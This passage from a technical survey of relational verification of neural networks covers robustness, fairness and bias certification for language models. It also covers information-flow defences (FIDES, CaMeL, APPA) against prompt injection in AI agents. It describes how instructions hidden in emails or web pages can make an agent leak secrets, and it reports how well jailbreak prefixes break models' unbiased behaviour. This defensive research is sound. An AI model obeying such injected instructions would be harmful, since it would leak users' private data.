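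In the 2025 study, Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, covering question answering, sentiment analysis, logical inference between sentences, and relations between named things. On average, 18% of the tests flagged a violation, ranging from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

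The tasks also had known answers, so the relational test could be compared with checking the answers directly. In about 11% of the tests, the model answered the original question correctly but the pair violated the relation, so checking the original answer alone would have missed the problem. In about 27%, the relational test missed a wrong original answer because the pair still satisfied the relation. This often happened because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs.

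Many reported violations are false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked over 900 by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the meaning too much or too little, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". The comparison of answers caused others. Asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model may answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are right. (The 62% cannot simply be multiplied by the 18%, because the manual check gave every relation the same weight, however often it failed.)

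Language models also violate the assumption, made in earlier sections, that the input determines the output. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine times each. Only 28% failed all ten times, and 38% failed in at most half of the runs. They don't consider this a major concern, since most failures recurred. But a pair of inputs that fails three times out of ten does not refute a requirement the way a failing pair does for a deterministic network. The requirement would have to specify how often the answers may disagree. Proofs about language models face this difficulty, among others.

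### Which violations matter

A genuine violation may still be of little interest if its inputs never occur in practice. Many of Hu and colleagues' searches started from images of random noise, and they count it as a strength that their pairs lie far from any real data. Such pairs matter if an attacker can send the network any image, but much less if the images come from a camera. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow, 2019) proposes considering only images that a generative model can produce, and *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes meaningful inputs with probabilistic programs. Both approaches only approximate the set of realistic inputs, so a search may still miss some realistic images and include some unrealistic ones. According to *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), fairness tools that use a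 model's gradients often fail to produce natural examples, while those that use only its outputs produce many duplicates.

Duplicates make violation counts hard to interpret. NOMOS treats two violations as the same only if they come from the same random choices, so a defendant whose predicted risk falls when three felonies are added, and also when four are added, counts twice. The 960 violations for the COMPAS network are different input pairs but may come from far fewer faults.

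The property itself can be debatable. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the relation that replacing a word with a synonym that preserves sentiment should not change the predicted sentiment, but someone has to decide which synonyms preserve it. Cho and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "superb" may make a film review more positive. Christakis and colleagues leave the choice of properties to the user and note that even a perfectly accurate model can violate one. If defendants with more felonies in some group reoffended less often, an accurate model would violate the rule that more felonies should not lower the predicted risk.

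### What a failed search shows

If a search finds no violation, the property may be true, or the search may have missed the inputs that violate it. NOMOS tested the felony rule in both directions, checking that predicted risk does not fall when felonies rise and does not rise when felonies fall. For the neural network, it found an average of 43 violations of the first rule and none of the second. But swapping the two defendants turns any violation of the first rule into a violation of the second. The second search presumably failed because it started from real defendants and removed felonies, and few may have had any to remove. The same argument applies to a rule about violent reoffending, so the models violated at least 26 of the 30 properties, not 24.

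Random tests support a statistical claim. If 5,000 independent tests find no violation, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of the tests this procedure generates would find one, because at any higher rate the chance of finding none would be below 5%. The claim covers only the distribution the tests come from, so it doesn't apply to the swapped pairs above or to inputs chosen by an attacker. A failed gradient search doesn't support even this kind of claim, because its steps are not random samples.

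Very rare violations require more efficient sampling. Li and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which estimates their probability in stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, with one sample in ten passing each stage. The samples that pass become starting points for the next stage.

A search proves that a property holds only if it covers every case. PyFair can do this for a small network by checking every combination of ReLU branches, if the solver's description of the network is exact. If it runs out of time before finishing, it reports the result as inconclusive. Huang and colleagues tried the exhaustive check on networks they had built to be fair, and found that the number of branches and the solver's running time limit the method to small networks.

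## Relational guarantees for recurrent networks, language models and agents

Every network discussed so far has a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as the frames of a recording, and applies the same layer at every step to the new input and to a hidden state left over from the step before. The smallest example has one neuron:

hₜ = ReLU(0.5·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with h₀ = 0 and every input xₜ between 0 and 1.

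### Recurrent networks

Unrolling turns a recurrent network into a feedforward one by making a copy of the layer for each step and feeding each copy's hidden state into the next. The unrolled network covers only one sequence length, and its size grows with that length. A layer of 50 ReLUs becomes 50,000 ReLUs over 1,000 steps, and verifying a property of two executions doubles that number.

Suppose two input sequences differ by at most 0.1 at every step. A ReLU never widens a gap, so the hidden states of the one-neuron network satisfy

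|Δhₜ| ≤ 0.5·|Δhₜ₋₁| + 0.1.

The bound is 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three. Each step halves the old difference before adding a new one of up to 0.1, so the bound approaches but never exceeds 0.2. If the weight were 1 instead of 0.5, the network would add up its inputs, and the bound would reach 100 after a thousand steps. Two sequences that differ by 0.1 in the same direction at every step would reach this bound, because their totals would be 100 apart.

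Relaxation can also make the bound grow when the true difference does not. If a recurrent network passes its state through the identity layer ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), the state never changes, but the difference bound doubles at every step, just as it doubles at every layer in a stack of them.

A verifier can avoid unrolling by using an invariant on the pair of hidden states. For the one-neuron network, |Δh| ≤ 0.2 is such an invariant. It holds at the start, when both states are 0. If it holds before a step, |Δh| afterwards is at most 0.5·0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it still holds. These two checks cover sequences of every length, as a loop invariant covers any number of iterations. Each check involves only one layer per copy of the network, so the verifier can often do it exactly. For the identity layer, splitting on the signs of s and s′ is enough for an exact check.

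The difficulty is finding an invariant that every step preserves and that is strong enough to prove the property. When the recurrent weight is 1, no constant bound works, and the invariant has to depend on time, as in |Δhₜ| ≤ 0.1·t. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) searches for invariants automatically, but only for single executions. This reduces a recurrent problem to simpler non-recurrent ones, and the paper reports that its prototype outperformed earlier tools by orders of magnitude. A proof about two executions must also align them. If one recording contains an extra frame, running the two copies in lockstep pairs every later frame with the wrong one, so the proof must let one copy take a step alone.

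A relational result with numbers comes from *DiffRNN* (2020), which compares two recurrent networks of similar structure on the same sequence. On average its bounds were 2.73 times more accurate than those of POPQORN, the leading verifier for recurrent networks at the time, and it ran 60% faster. It also handles LSTMs, recurrent networks that control their memory by multiplying it by learned gates. A product needs its own difference rule,

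ab − a′b′ = a(b − b′) + b′(a − a′),

so the verifier needs bounds on the values a and b′ as well as on the differences. The same rule would apply to two sequences entering one network, but published numbers for that case are hard to find.

### Prompts that differ in one attribute

For language models, a common relational requirement is counterfactual consistency: changing only a person's gender or race in a prompt should not change how the model treats them. Let X be the part of the prompt that stays the same, A and A′ two values of the attribute, and L the model. Noninterference would require L(X, A) = L(X, A′) word for word, which a harmless switch from "he" to "she" would already violate. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, therefore compare the two responses with a detector D, which returns 0 when it finds no bias:

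D(L(X, A), L(X, A′)) = 0.

They leave out prompts where the attribute should affect the answer, such as a question about how to prepare for becoming a parent.

Requiring this for every X would be pointless, because attackers can almost always find some text that makes a model misbehave. Chaudhary and colleagues ask instead how often the relation holds when the prompts come from a specified distribution. Their tool, LLMCert-B, works as follows:

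1. Fix a pair of prompts, for instance asking the model to complete a sentence about a profession for a man and for a woman.
2. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of both prompts.
3. Collect one response to each prompt and run the detector on the two responses.
4. Repeat with 50 independent prefixes and count the unbiased results.

The Clopper-Pearson method (1934) turns the count into a confidence interval for p, the true probability of an unbiased result. If all 50 results are unbiased, the 95% interval runs from 0.93 to 1. The lower end is the value of p at which 50 unbiased results in a row would have a probability of 2.5% (0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 0.025). If one of the 50 is biased, the lower end drops to 0.89. To certify that p is at least 0.99, the tool would need about 370 unbiased results in a row.

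The table shows results for 250 pairs of prompts about professions, with intervals averaged over the pairs. A jailbreak is text written to get around a model's safety training. The last column uses prefixes that mix and alter several known jailbreaks.

| Model | Unbiased without prefix | Interval, random tokens as prefix | Interval, mixed jailbreaks as prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.22–0.42 |
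| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.60–0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A refusal to answer also counts as unbiased, which explains some of the high scores.

Mistral's row shows that a certificate for one prompt distribution implies little about another. The model is almost certainly unbiased more than 90% of the time when random tokens precede the prompts, but it is unbiased less than half the time when altered jailbreaks precede the same prompts. The random-token distribution includes jailbreaks of the right length, but each is too unlikely to noticeably affect the average.

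A certificate transfers to a new distribution only if we can bound how much the distribution changes. For example, if no prefix is more than twice as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, a failure rate of at most 7% becomes at most 14%. An attacker who always sends the same jailbreak exceeds any such limit.

The certificate also depends on the detector, whose results on the profession prompts matched human judgement in 76% of cases. Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so up to about 12 of the 250 intervals in an average may be wrong.

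In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide a small programming language for writing such specifications, including relational ones. It has built-in support for drawing prompts independently, and the interval is valid only if they are drawn that way. They argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for real deployments.

### When one prompt has many answers

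The relation D(L(X, A), L(X, A′)) = 0 treats L as a deterministic function. But a language model usually draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so unequal outputs do not show that the attribute had any effect. There are several ways to fix the definition.

Generalized noninterference compares the sets of possible outputs, so it cannot detect whether an attribute in the prompt affects a language model's answer if the model gives every token some positive probability. Every text is then a possible response to every prompt, and the sets are equal however strong the effect.

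A relational property can also require a model to have equal output probabilities for two prompts. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 for one prompt and 0.5 for the other. The distributions differ by 0.1, but two independent runs, one on each prompt, disagree half the time. They would also disagree half the time if both probabilities were 0.5, so counting disagreements doesn't measure the effect of changing the prompt.

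Sharing the random numbers between the runs removes this noise. Suppose both runs use the same random number r, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answers "yes" when r is below its probability of "yes". The answers differ only when r lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes recent work that couples the sampling in this way. With r fixed, the model is a function again and the earlier definitions apply. But the result depends on how the sampler uses r. If one run answered "yes" for r below 0.5 and the other for r above 0.5, the distributions would be identical and the answers would always differ. Equal answers for every r therefore imply equal distributions, but the converse does not hold.

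LLMCert-B avoids the question by including the model's randomness in p. It draws one response per prompt, independently, so p covers both the choice of prefix and the sampling of responses. Some disagreement due to chance alone therefore counts against the model if the detector flags it.

*BEAVER* (2025) bounds the chance that a model's response to a single prompt meets a constraint. It has no sampling error because it uses the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. If "yes" has probability 0.5 and meets the constraint, and "no" has probability 0.2 and violates it, the chance of meeting the constraint lies between 0.5 and 0.8, whatever the remaining outputs are. Exploring more outputs narrows the range, and the bounds are certain at every step. The ranges for two prompts can settle a relational question about that pair. If the probability of a loan refusal is between 0.5 and 0.6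 for one applicant and between 0.2 and 0.3 for the other, the gap is between 0.2 and 0.4.

The Lumos paper combines both kinds of guarantee by sampling prompts and applying *BEAVER* to each one. It concludes with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small open model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses when given a prompt drawn from a distribution of adversarial prompts.

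### Obstacles to bound propagation

*BEAVER* analyzes one prompt at a time. Proving a property for every prompt in a region would require propagating bounds through the model, which is difficult for several reasons.

The first difficulty is multiplication. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention, which multiplies numbers that all depend on the input. For a product ab with both factors between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds allow any value from −1 to 1 at a = b = 0, where the true product is 0. Attention layers also apply softmax, and the errors compound across the dozens of layers in a large model.

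Text also lacks the small perturbations ε that keep difference bounds tight, because replacing one word changes its numerical representation by a large amount. Each generated token becomes part of the next input, so if a tiny difference in scores changes one token, the two executions read different texts from then on. Chaudhary and colleagues estimate that a context of 2,000 tokens allows around 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, too many to enumerate. The weights of many widely used models are also secret, so an outside verifier could not run the computation.

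### Labels around an unverified model

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and carries out the actions it requests, such as reading a mailbox or sending a message. These actions are called tool calls. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them. Preventing it is a matter of noninterference. Let calls(q, c) be the consequential tool calls that the agent makes for a user's request q when it reads untrusted content c. The requirement is

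calls(q, c) = calls(q, c′) for all q, c and c′.

Nobody can prove this about the model, but the software around it can enforce something close to it. The technique is information-flow control, and FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, is a clear example. Every piece of data gets a label with two parts:

- Integrity is either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds is untrusted.
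- Confidentiality is the set of people allowed to read the data. Anything derived from two sources gets the people on both lists.

FIDES uses labels similar to those that protect users who share a batch. In the batch setting, a checker follows each operation inside the network, while FIDES treats the model as a black box and gives each response the combined label of everything the model read. This is sound even if an attacker fully controls the model's answer, but it raises false alarms when the model ignored the untrusted text.

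A policy check compares labels before each tool call. The trusted-action policy allows a call only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to make it. The permitted-flow policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

### A summary of two emails

A user asks the agent to summarise two budget emails and send the summary to Ben. Ana, Ben and Cy may read the first email, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read the second. Anyone could have written the emails, so their text is untrusted.

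| Step | Where the result goes | Integrity | Allowed readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User makes the request | Planner's context | Trusted | Everyone |
| Agent reads the emails | Variables v₁ and v₂ | Untrusted | Ana, Ben, Cy for v₁; Ben, Cy, Dee for v₂ |
| Isolated model summarises v₁ and v₂ | Variable v₃ | Untrusted | Ben, Cy |
| Planner requests "send v₃ to Ben" | Policy check | Trusted decision, untrusted text | Ben is on the list |

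The planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, receives only the names v₁, v₂ and v₃, so the text of the emails cannot influence its choices. A second model, with no access to tools, writes the summary. The decision to send and the choice of recipient come from the user's request, and Ben may read both emails, so the call passes either policy.

If the planner had read the emails itself, its context would have become untrusted, and the system would have blocked any later call that requires a trusted decision, such as a payment. This would have happened even though both emails were harmless, because the labels do not depend on content. The table also shows a gap in the protection. An instruction hidden in an email can still make the isolated model write an empty or false summary, because the policy constrains which calls the agent makes but leaves the message text untrusted.

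In some tasks, the planner's actions must depend on untrusted data, such as creating a calendar entry only if an email requests a meeting. For these tasks, FIDES lets the isolated model return a single yes or no, which the planner may read. A policy can allow this influence because one bit is too small to carry an instruction.

### FIDES and CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also separates a planner from an isolated model. The planner writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python, and a policy layer checks where the data for each tool call came from.

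CaMeL and FIDES differ mainly in when the agent may revise its plan. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a plan in CaMeL cannot depend on the results of tool calls, while the planner in FIDES may open a variable if it accepts the untrusted label and the restrictions that follow. CaMeL's design therefore prevents an attacker from changing the plan, while FIDES can attempt more tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that even restricted Python has features, such as exceptions that alter the order of execution, that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

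Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated workplaces. The basic planner has no variables and reads everything directly. The last four columns give the share of user tasks completed without attacks.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
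| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks account for the zero attack counts. Hiding data in variables recovers about 8 points of the lost usefulness on average. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored as successful attacks but that Costa and colleagues judged harmless after inspection.

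The zeros are less surprising given that Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, which made the labels correct by design. In a real mailbox, somebody has to decide which sources to trust without knowing the attacks. Any such policy would also lose some of the same tasks, because a task like "read this file and follow its instructions" requires the influence that noninterference forbids.

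### Approvals and recovery

When a policy blocks a call, the agent can ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that, to be fair, such agents should be compared with ordinary agents that ask before every consequential action, and they count the approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini model on AgentDojo, a basic agent needed 48.2 approvals on its completed tasks, a basic agent with labels needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. The share of tasks completed without any approval was 24.3%, 35.5% and 50.1%, respectively.

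The agent PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES and tells the planner what the labels and policies are, so that it can avoid plans that the policies would block. It completed 59.1% of tasks without approval. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which relabels it as trusted. For an email with ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but if the user overlooks a hidden instruction, the protection for that email is gone. With the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The count includes only completed tasks, so part of the reduction could come from tasks that PRUDENTIA failed.

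Labels only become more restrictive as an agent reads, so an agent that has read a confidential document cannot make its context public again by reading more. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that a call blocked for this reason stays blocked whatever the agent reads next. APPA therefore offers ways to lift or avoid the block, such as a one-time ruling for a single call, or a disposable copy of the agent that reads the risky document and returns only an answer of a fixed form.

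APPA also adds the label that a tool is expected to produce to the agent's current label before checking the call. Otherwise, a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call would pass the check, because the agent's label is still harmless before the call.

In 6,600 test episodes, APPA kept between 64.2% and 91% of tasks working, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes with its protection on. An independent test would be welcome, because the team built one of the benchmarks itself and the corresponding author lists an address at a company, Archestra. The attacks were also a fixed set, so the absence of successes is weak evidence that APPA would stop an attacker who adapts.

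### What the theorems leave out

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Take one run of the agent and record the sequence of tool calls it made, as a function g that turns the initial data into the final data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any two sets of initial data d₁ and d₂ that agree on everything public,

g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on everything public.

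This compares two executions, as noninterference does, but it forces both to make the same calls, so it misses what an observer can learn from which calls the agent makes. Suppose an agent reads a private medical note and then sends a public newsletter to an outside address only if the note mentions an illness. The newsletter contains nothing secret, but whether it arrives reveals whether the note mentions an illness. Costa and colleagues explain that ruling out such implicit flows would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent has read anything private. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic.

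The theorem also does not cover timing or the length of network messages. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude timing too, and describe their result as a guarantee about authorised and recorded releases, "not general noninterference".

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two deliberate exceptions to the guarantee. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive data, and endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. After either one, the theorem no longer protects that data, so its security depends on whether the exception was a sound decision. PRUDENTIA includes endorsement but not declassification, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

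### Security relative to an agent that ignores injections

Writing a release policy for every task takes a lot of work, and noninterference rules out many useful agents. For example, an assistant that answers any emailed meeting request with the user's free hours violates noninterference because the sender learns something private, even though the user wants to share it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks.

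In simplified form, let out(s, c) be what the attacker observes when the user's private data is s and the attacker sends content c. If the real agent gives

out(s₁, c) ≠ out(s₂, c) for some c,

then the reference must give different observations for s₁ and s₂ on some content c′, which need not equal c. An injected "send your calendar" is therefore acceptable in the meeting example, because a genuine request would have revealed the same calendar. An injected "also include the password reset code" is a leak, because no email makes the reference send the code. The words "some content c′" make this a property that mixes "for all" with "there exists", so self-composition alone can't check it. Dongol handles the randomness of the model by giving both runs the same random seed.

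The main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that takes tools away from the agent. Every plan is relatively secure if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. If the agent instead reads an email and then a secret before it locks its "send" tool, an injected call can send the secret. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model's schedule for obeying injections doesn't depend on secrets. Dongol checked the theory and 25 example agents in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant.

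Under the fence, an agent that must reply to an email after reading it can no longer do so. Relative security doesn't capture this loss because the reference runs under the same monitor. Even a monitor that blocks every call is secure in this sense, so Dongol says that task completion needs a separate check. The framework also requires a plan that is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. It excludes agents whose model chooses every call, which seems to rule out the flexible planning of FIDES. It also does not cover injections that make an agent do harm without leaking anything.

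In one example, a timing leak survives a careful defence. The user approves the exact text of each reply, and the monitor allows only one sending of that text. An injected instruction makes the model try to send a private value s. If s differs from the approved reply, the monitor blocks the injected call and the planned reply goes out. If s equals the reply, the injected call goes through and the monitor blocks the planned one. The attacker receives the same single message either way, so the agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees only messages. But the message arrives one step earlier in the second case, so an attacker with a clock learns whether s equals the approved reply.

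## Why several executions cost more to verify than one

Methods that use labels around an agent or statistics over sampled prompts work on models of any size because they ignore individual neurons. Verifiers that analyze individual neurons can handle only much smaller networks, and the size limit is even lower for relational properties. These properties require more computation partly because the verifier must analyze several copies of the network. For global properties, it must also cover a wide input domain, and for a shared perturbation, it must determine which inputs can fail together.

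### The same complexity class, but a larger problem

The 2017 paper on Reluplex proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a linear requirement is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if given a short hint, and the NP-complete questions are the hardest in it. Here the hint is an activation pattern, which gives the sign of every unstable ReLU's input. The network is linear within one pattern, so solving a linear program shows whether that pattern contains a violation.

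The same argument works for k executions. The hint consists of k patterns, one for each copy, and the linear program contains all the copies and the constraints that link their inputs. The running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), violates global robustness for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Under the hint "x ≥ 0 and x′ ≥ 0", the output difference is x − x′, which can be as large as 0.1 and so exceeds δ.

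Finding a violation of a k-safety property therefore stays in NP, provided that the conditions Φ and Ψ consist of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The problem is at least as hard as the ordinary one, which is the case k = 1. This argument does not cover properties that mix "for all" with "there exists". For example, to refute generalized noninterference, one has to show that no matching execution exists, and solving one linear program is not enough to show that.

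Two problems in the same complexity class can still take very different amounts of time to solve. A network with u unstable ReLUs has up to 2ᵘ activation patterns, and k copies have up to 2ᵏᵘ. For u = 30, that is up to about a billion patterns for one execution and a billion billion for two. Banerjee and Singh note that an exact mixed-integer program for k executions needs, in the worst case, an integer variable for every ReLU in every copy. They consider this approach infeasible in practice even for small networks.

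The number of patterns also depends on how the user writes the property. Suppose a fairness property requires all ten values of a sensitive attribute to lead to the same label. When u = 30, a product network with ten copies has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Comparing each of the other nine values with the first proves the same property using nine separate problems of up to 2⁶⁰ patterns each.

Most activation patterns never occur. Suppose a network has one input and a single hidden layer of 30 ReLUs, each of which changes sign at a different point of the domain. The 30 points divide the domain into 31 intervals, so one execution has only 31 possible patterns. Two executions on unrelated inputs have 31² = 961 possible combinations of patterns. If the inputs are at most ε apart and the points are more than ε apart, at most one point lies between the inputs. This leaves 91 combinations, 31 with both inputs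 in the same interval and 60 with the inputs in neighbouring intervals, so bounding the distance between the inputs rules out about nine tenths of the combinations. To benefit from this in a deep network, a verifier has to track how the two executions are related at each layer.

Copies also take up memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the difficulty of verifying large networks to memory. Its framework, CoVeNN, splits a large problem into a sequence of smaller ones, each relying on assumptions that the framework computes and refines. On seven networks and 140 specifications, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers. A similar approach might suit product networks, but the assumptions would have to include how far apart the copies are, as the pieces in Wang and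 colleagues' interleaving encoding do.

### Covering a whole domain

Local robustness concerns a small box around one input. For the running example with x₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, x stays between 0.4 and 0.6, where both ReLUs are stable, so the network is linear there. Global robustness covers all of [−1, 1], where both ReLUs are unstable.

One remedy is to cut the domain into cells and verify each cell separately. Suppose a verifier computes the exact output range of each copy but ignores how the two outputs are related. In the cell where x lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the second input x′ can lie between 0.3 and 0.6. The outputs have the same ranges as the inputs, so the verifier can only conclude that the outputs differ by at most 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. In general, a cell of width w away from 0 gives a bound of 0.1 + w.

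To prove a difference of at most 0.1 + t, the verifier therefore needs cells no wider than t. It needs 20 equal cells for t = 0.1 and 200 for t = 0.01. It cannot prove the exact value, 0.1, with any finite number of cells.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The average of |x₁|, …, |x₁₀| also changes by at most 0.1 when every input changes by at most 0.1, and a cell of width w in every coordinate again gives a bound of 0.1 + w. For t = 0.1, the verifier needs 20¹⁰ cells, or about 10¹³. At a million cells per second, the proof would take about four months.

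Splitting on the signs of the inputs in both copies proves the exact value but takes up to 4¹⁰ cases (about a million). Bounding each difference variable with two lines proves the same value without splitting, because the lines depend only on the distance between x and x′.

### SABRE's scaling test

Fukuda and colleagues measured how wider domains affect SABRE, which splits on the signs of differences. They let between an eighth and all of the input coordinates vary, and drew 45 global robustness problems at random for each setting. The last two columns are for the versions of the search that split individual neurons.

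| Inputs that vary | Mean unstable ReLUs (of 2,068) | Solved by SABRE | SABRE's cases per solved problem | Solved by splitting neurons, BaBSR score | Solved by splitting neurons, SABRE's dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17 | 41 | 17 | 39 | 40 |
| 25% | 36 | 40 | 39 | 28 | 28 |
| 50% | 83 | 35 | 78 | 20 | 18 |
| 100% | 406 | 24 | 76 | 15 | 17 |

The total of 2,068 is twice the size of their fully connected MNIST network, so it presumably counts both copies. As in the earlier results, the solved columns leave out problems that RaVeN solves on its own, so the true numbers solved may be slightly higher.

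Eight times as many varying inputs produced 24 times as many unstable ReLUs. In the first layer, a neuron's input range widens roughly in proportion to the number of varying inputs. Later layers receive these wider ranges and widen them further.

The number of possible patterns rose from 2¹⁷ to 2⁴⁰⁶, or about 10¹²², while the number of solved problems fell by less than half. Splitting on differences scales better than splitting on neurons. The three searches solved nearly the same number of problems when an eighth of the inputs varied, but when all of them varied, SABRE solved 24 and the other two solved 15 and 17. The average number of cases stops rising in the last row, probably because the average covers only solved problems, which excludes the hardest ones.

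### Which executions can fail together

Global robustness involves two executions, but the k-UAP problem may involve 50. Its answer depends on which images one perturbation can make the network misclassify together, and k images form 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty groups, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 images. Even if we count only groups of four, there are 230,300. With ten labels, each of these groups has 6,561 combinations of wrong labels, which makes about 1.5 billion separate problems.

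Many of these problems are redundant. If no perturbation breaks both image 1 and image 2, none breaks a larger group that contains them. A proof for this pair settles a quarter of all the groups that can be formed from the 50 images. That proof alone raises the certified accuracy by only one image, because the other 48 might still fail along with one of the pair.

RACoon uses at most 56 groups. RABBit, by Suresh and colleagues, runs until its time limit, while Zeng and colleagues leave the choice to a solver.

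RaVeN, the verifier from *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, tracks differences between pairs of executions, which takes more computation as the number of executions grows. A verifier that tracked every pair would need 10 difference variables per neuron for five executions and 1,225 for 50.

### The methods side by side

The rows follow the order in which earlier sections explain the methods. The sizes come from the developers' own tests or from later comparisons, which used different hardware and time limits, so they are only rough orders of magnitude.

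| Method | Property | Guarantee | Size reached | Tracked between executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou on a product network | Same label for similar inputs, above a confidence threshold | Sound; false counterexamples possible | 50 neurons | Inputs |
| MILP for two copies | Global robustness | Exact | 32 hidden neurons; 64 took over a day | Inputs |
| ITNE algorithm | Global robustness | Sound upper bound | 5,824 hidden neurons | Difference at every neuron |
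| VHAGaR | Smallest confidence that protects a label | Lower and upper bounds; exact if the search finishes | 2,077 neurons | Which matching neurons are equal or ordered |
| RaVeN | Global robustness, monotonicity, k-UAP | Sound, incomplete | 9,518 neurons on small boxes; batches of five images | Difference at every neuron |
| TwoSafe | Same label for similar inputs, above a confidence threshold | Sound; false alarms possible | 500 ReLUs, all admissible inputs | Difference at every neuron |
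| Zeng and colleagues' program | k-UAP | Sound, incomplete | 1,000 images | Shared perturbation |
| RACoon | k-UAP | Sound, incomplete | 2.5 million parameters; up to 50 images | Shared perturbation, jointly tuned bounds |
| RABBit | k-UAP | Sound, incomplete | 50 images in up to 50 minutes | Same as RACoon, with split cases |
| SABRE | Global robustness | Sound, incomplete | 9,518 neurons on small boxes | Differences and their signs |
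| Libra | A sensitive attribute never changes the label | Exact on the boxes it settles | 20 hidden neurons | Shared non-sensitive inputs |
| Batch checker | One user's output is independent of other users' inputs | Proof for any weights, at fixed input sizes | Public models from Hugging Face, in under 30 minutes | Which users' data reached each number |
| Random or gradient search | Any k-safety property | Counterexamples only | Any network that runs | Inputs |
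| LLMCert-B | Unbiased answers to paired prompts | Confidence interval for one prompt distribution | GPT-4 and similar models | Shared part of the prompt |

The k-UAP tools handle networks with millions of parameters because the inputs around each image form only a small box, on which many ReLUs are stable. Verification becomes harder as the number of images grows. Global robustness involves just two executions, but its input domain can be enormous, and SABRE and RaVeN scaled to networks with thousands of neurons only on small boxes.

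Among the methods that compute numerical bounds, the exact MILP was run on the smallest networks. The methods that reach the largest models give up the most precision or certainty. A network's structure can matter as much as its size, since VHAGaR timed out on a network of only 20 neurons.

### Writing relational questions in a standard format

With version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard query language for network verifiers, users no longer have to merge the copies of a network by hand. Daggitt (2025) announced it in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* on 14 December 2025, together with parsing libraries that developers can add to their verifiers.

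The following version 2.0 query is a search for a counterexample to global robustness in the running example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.15. It omits the version line.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input X2 float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y2 float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
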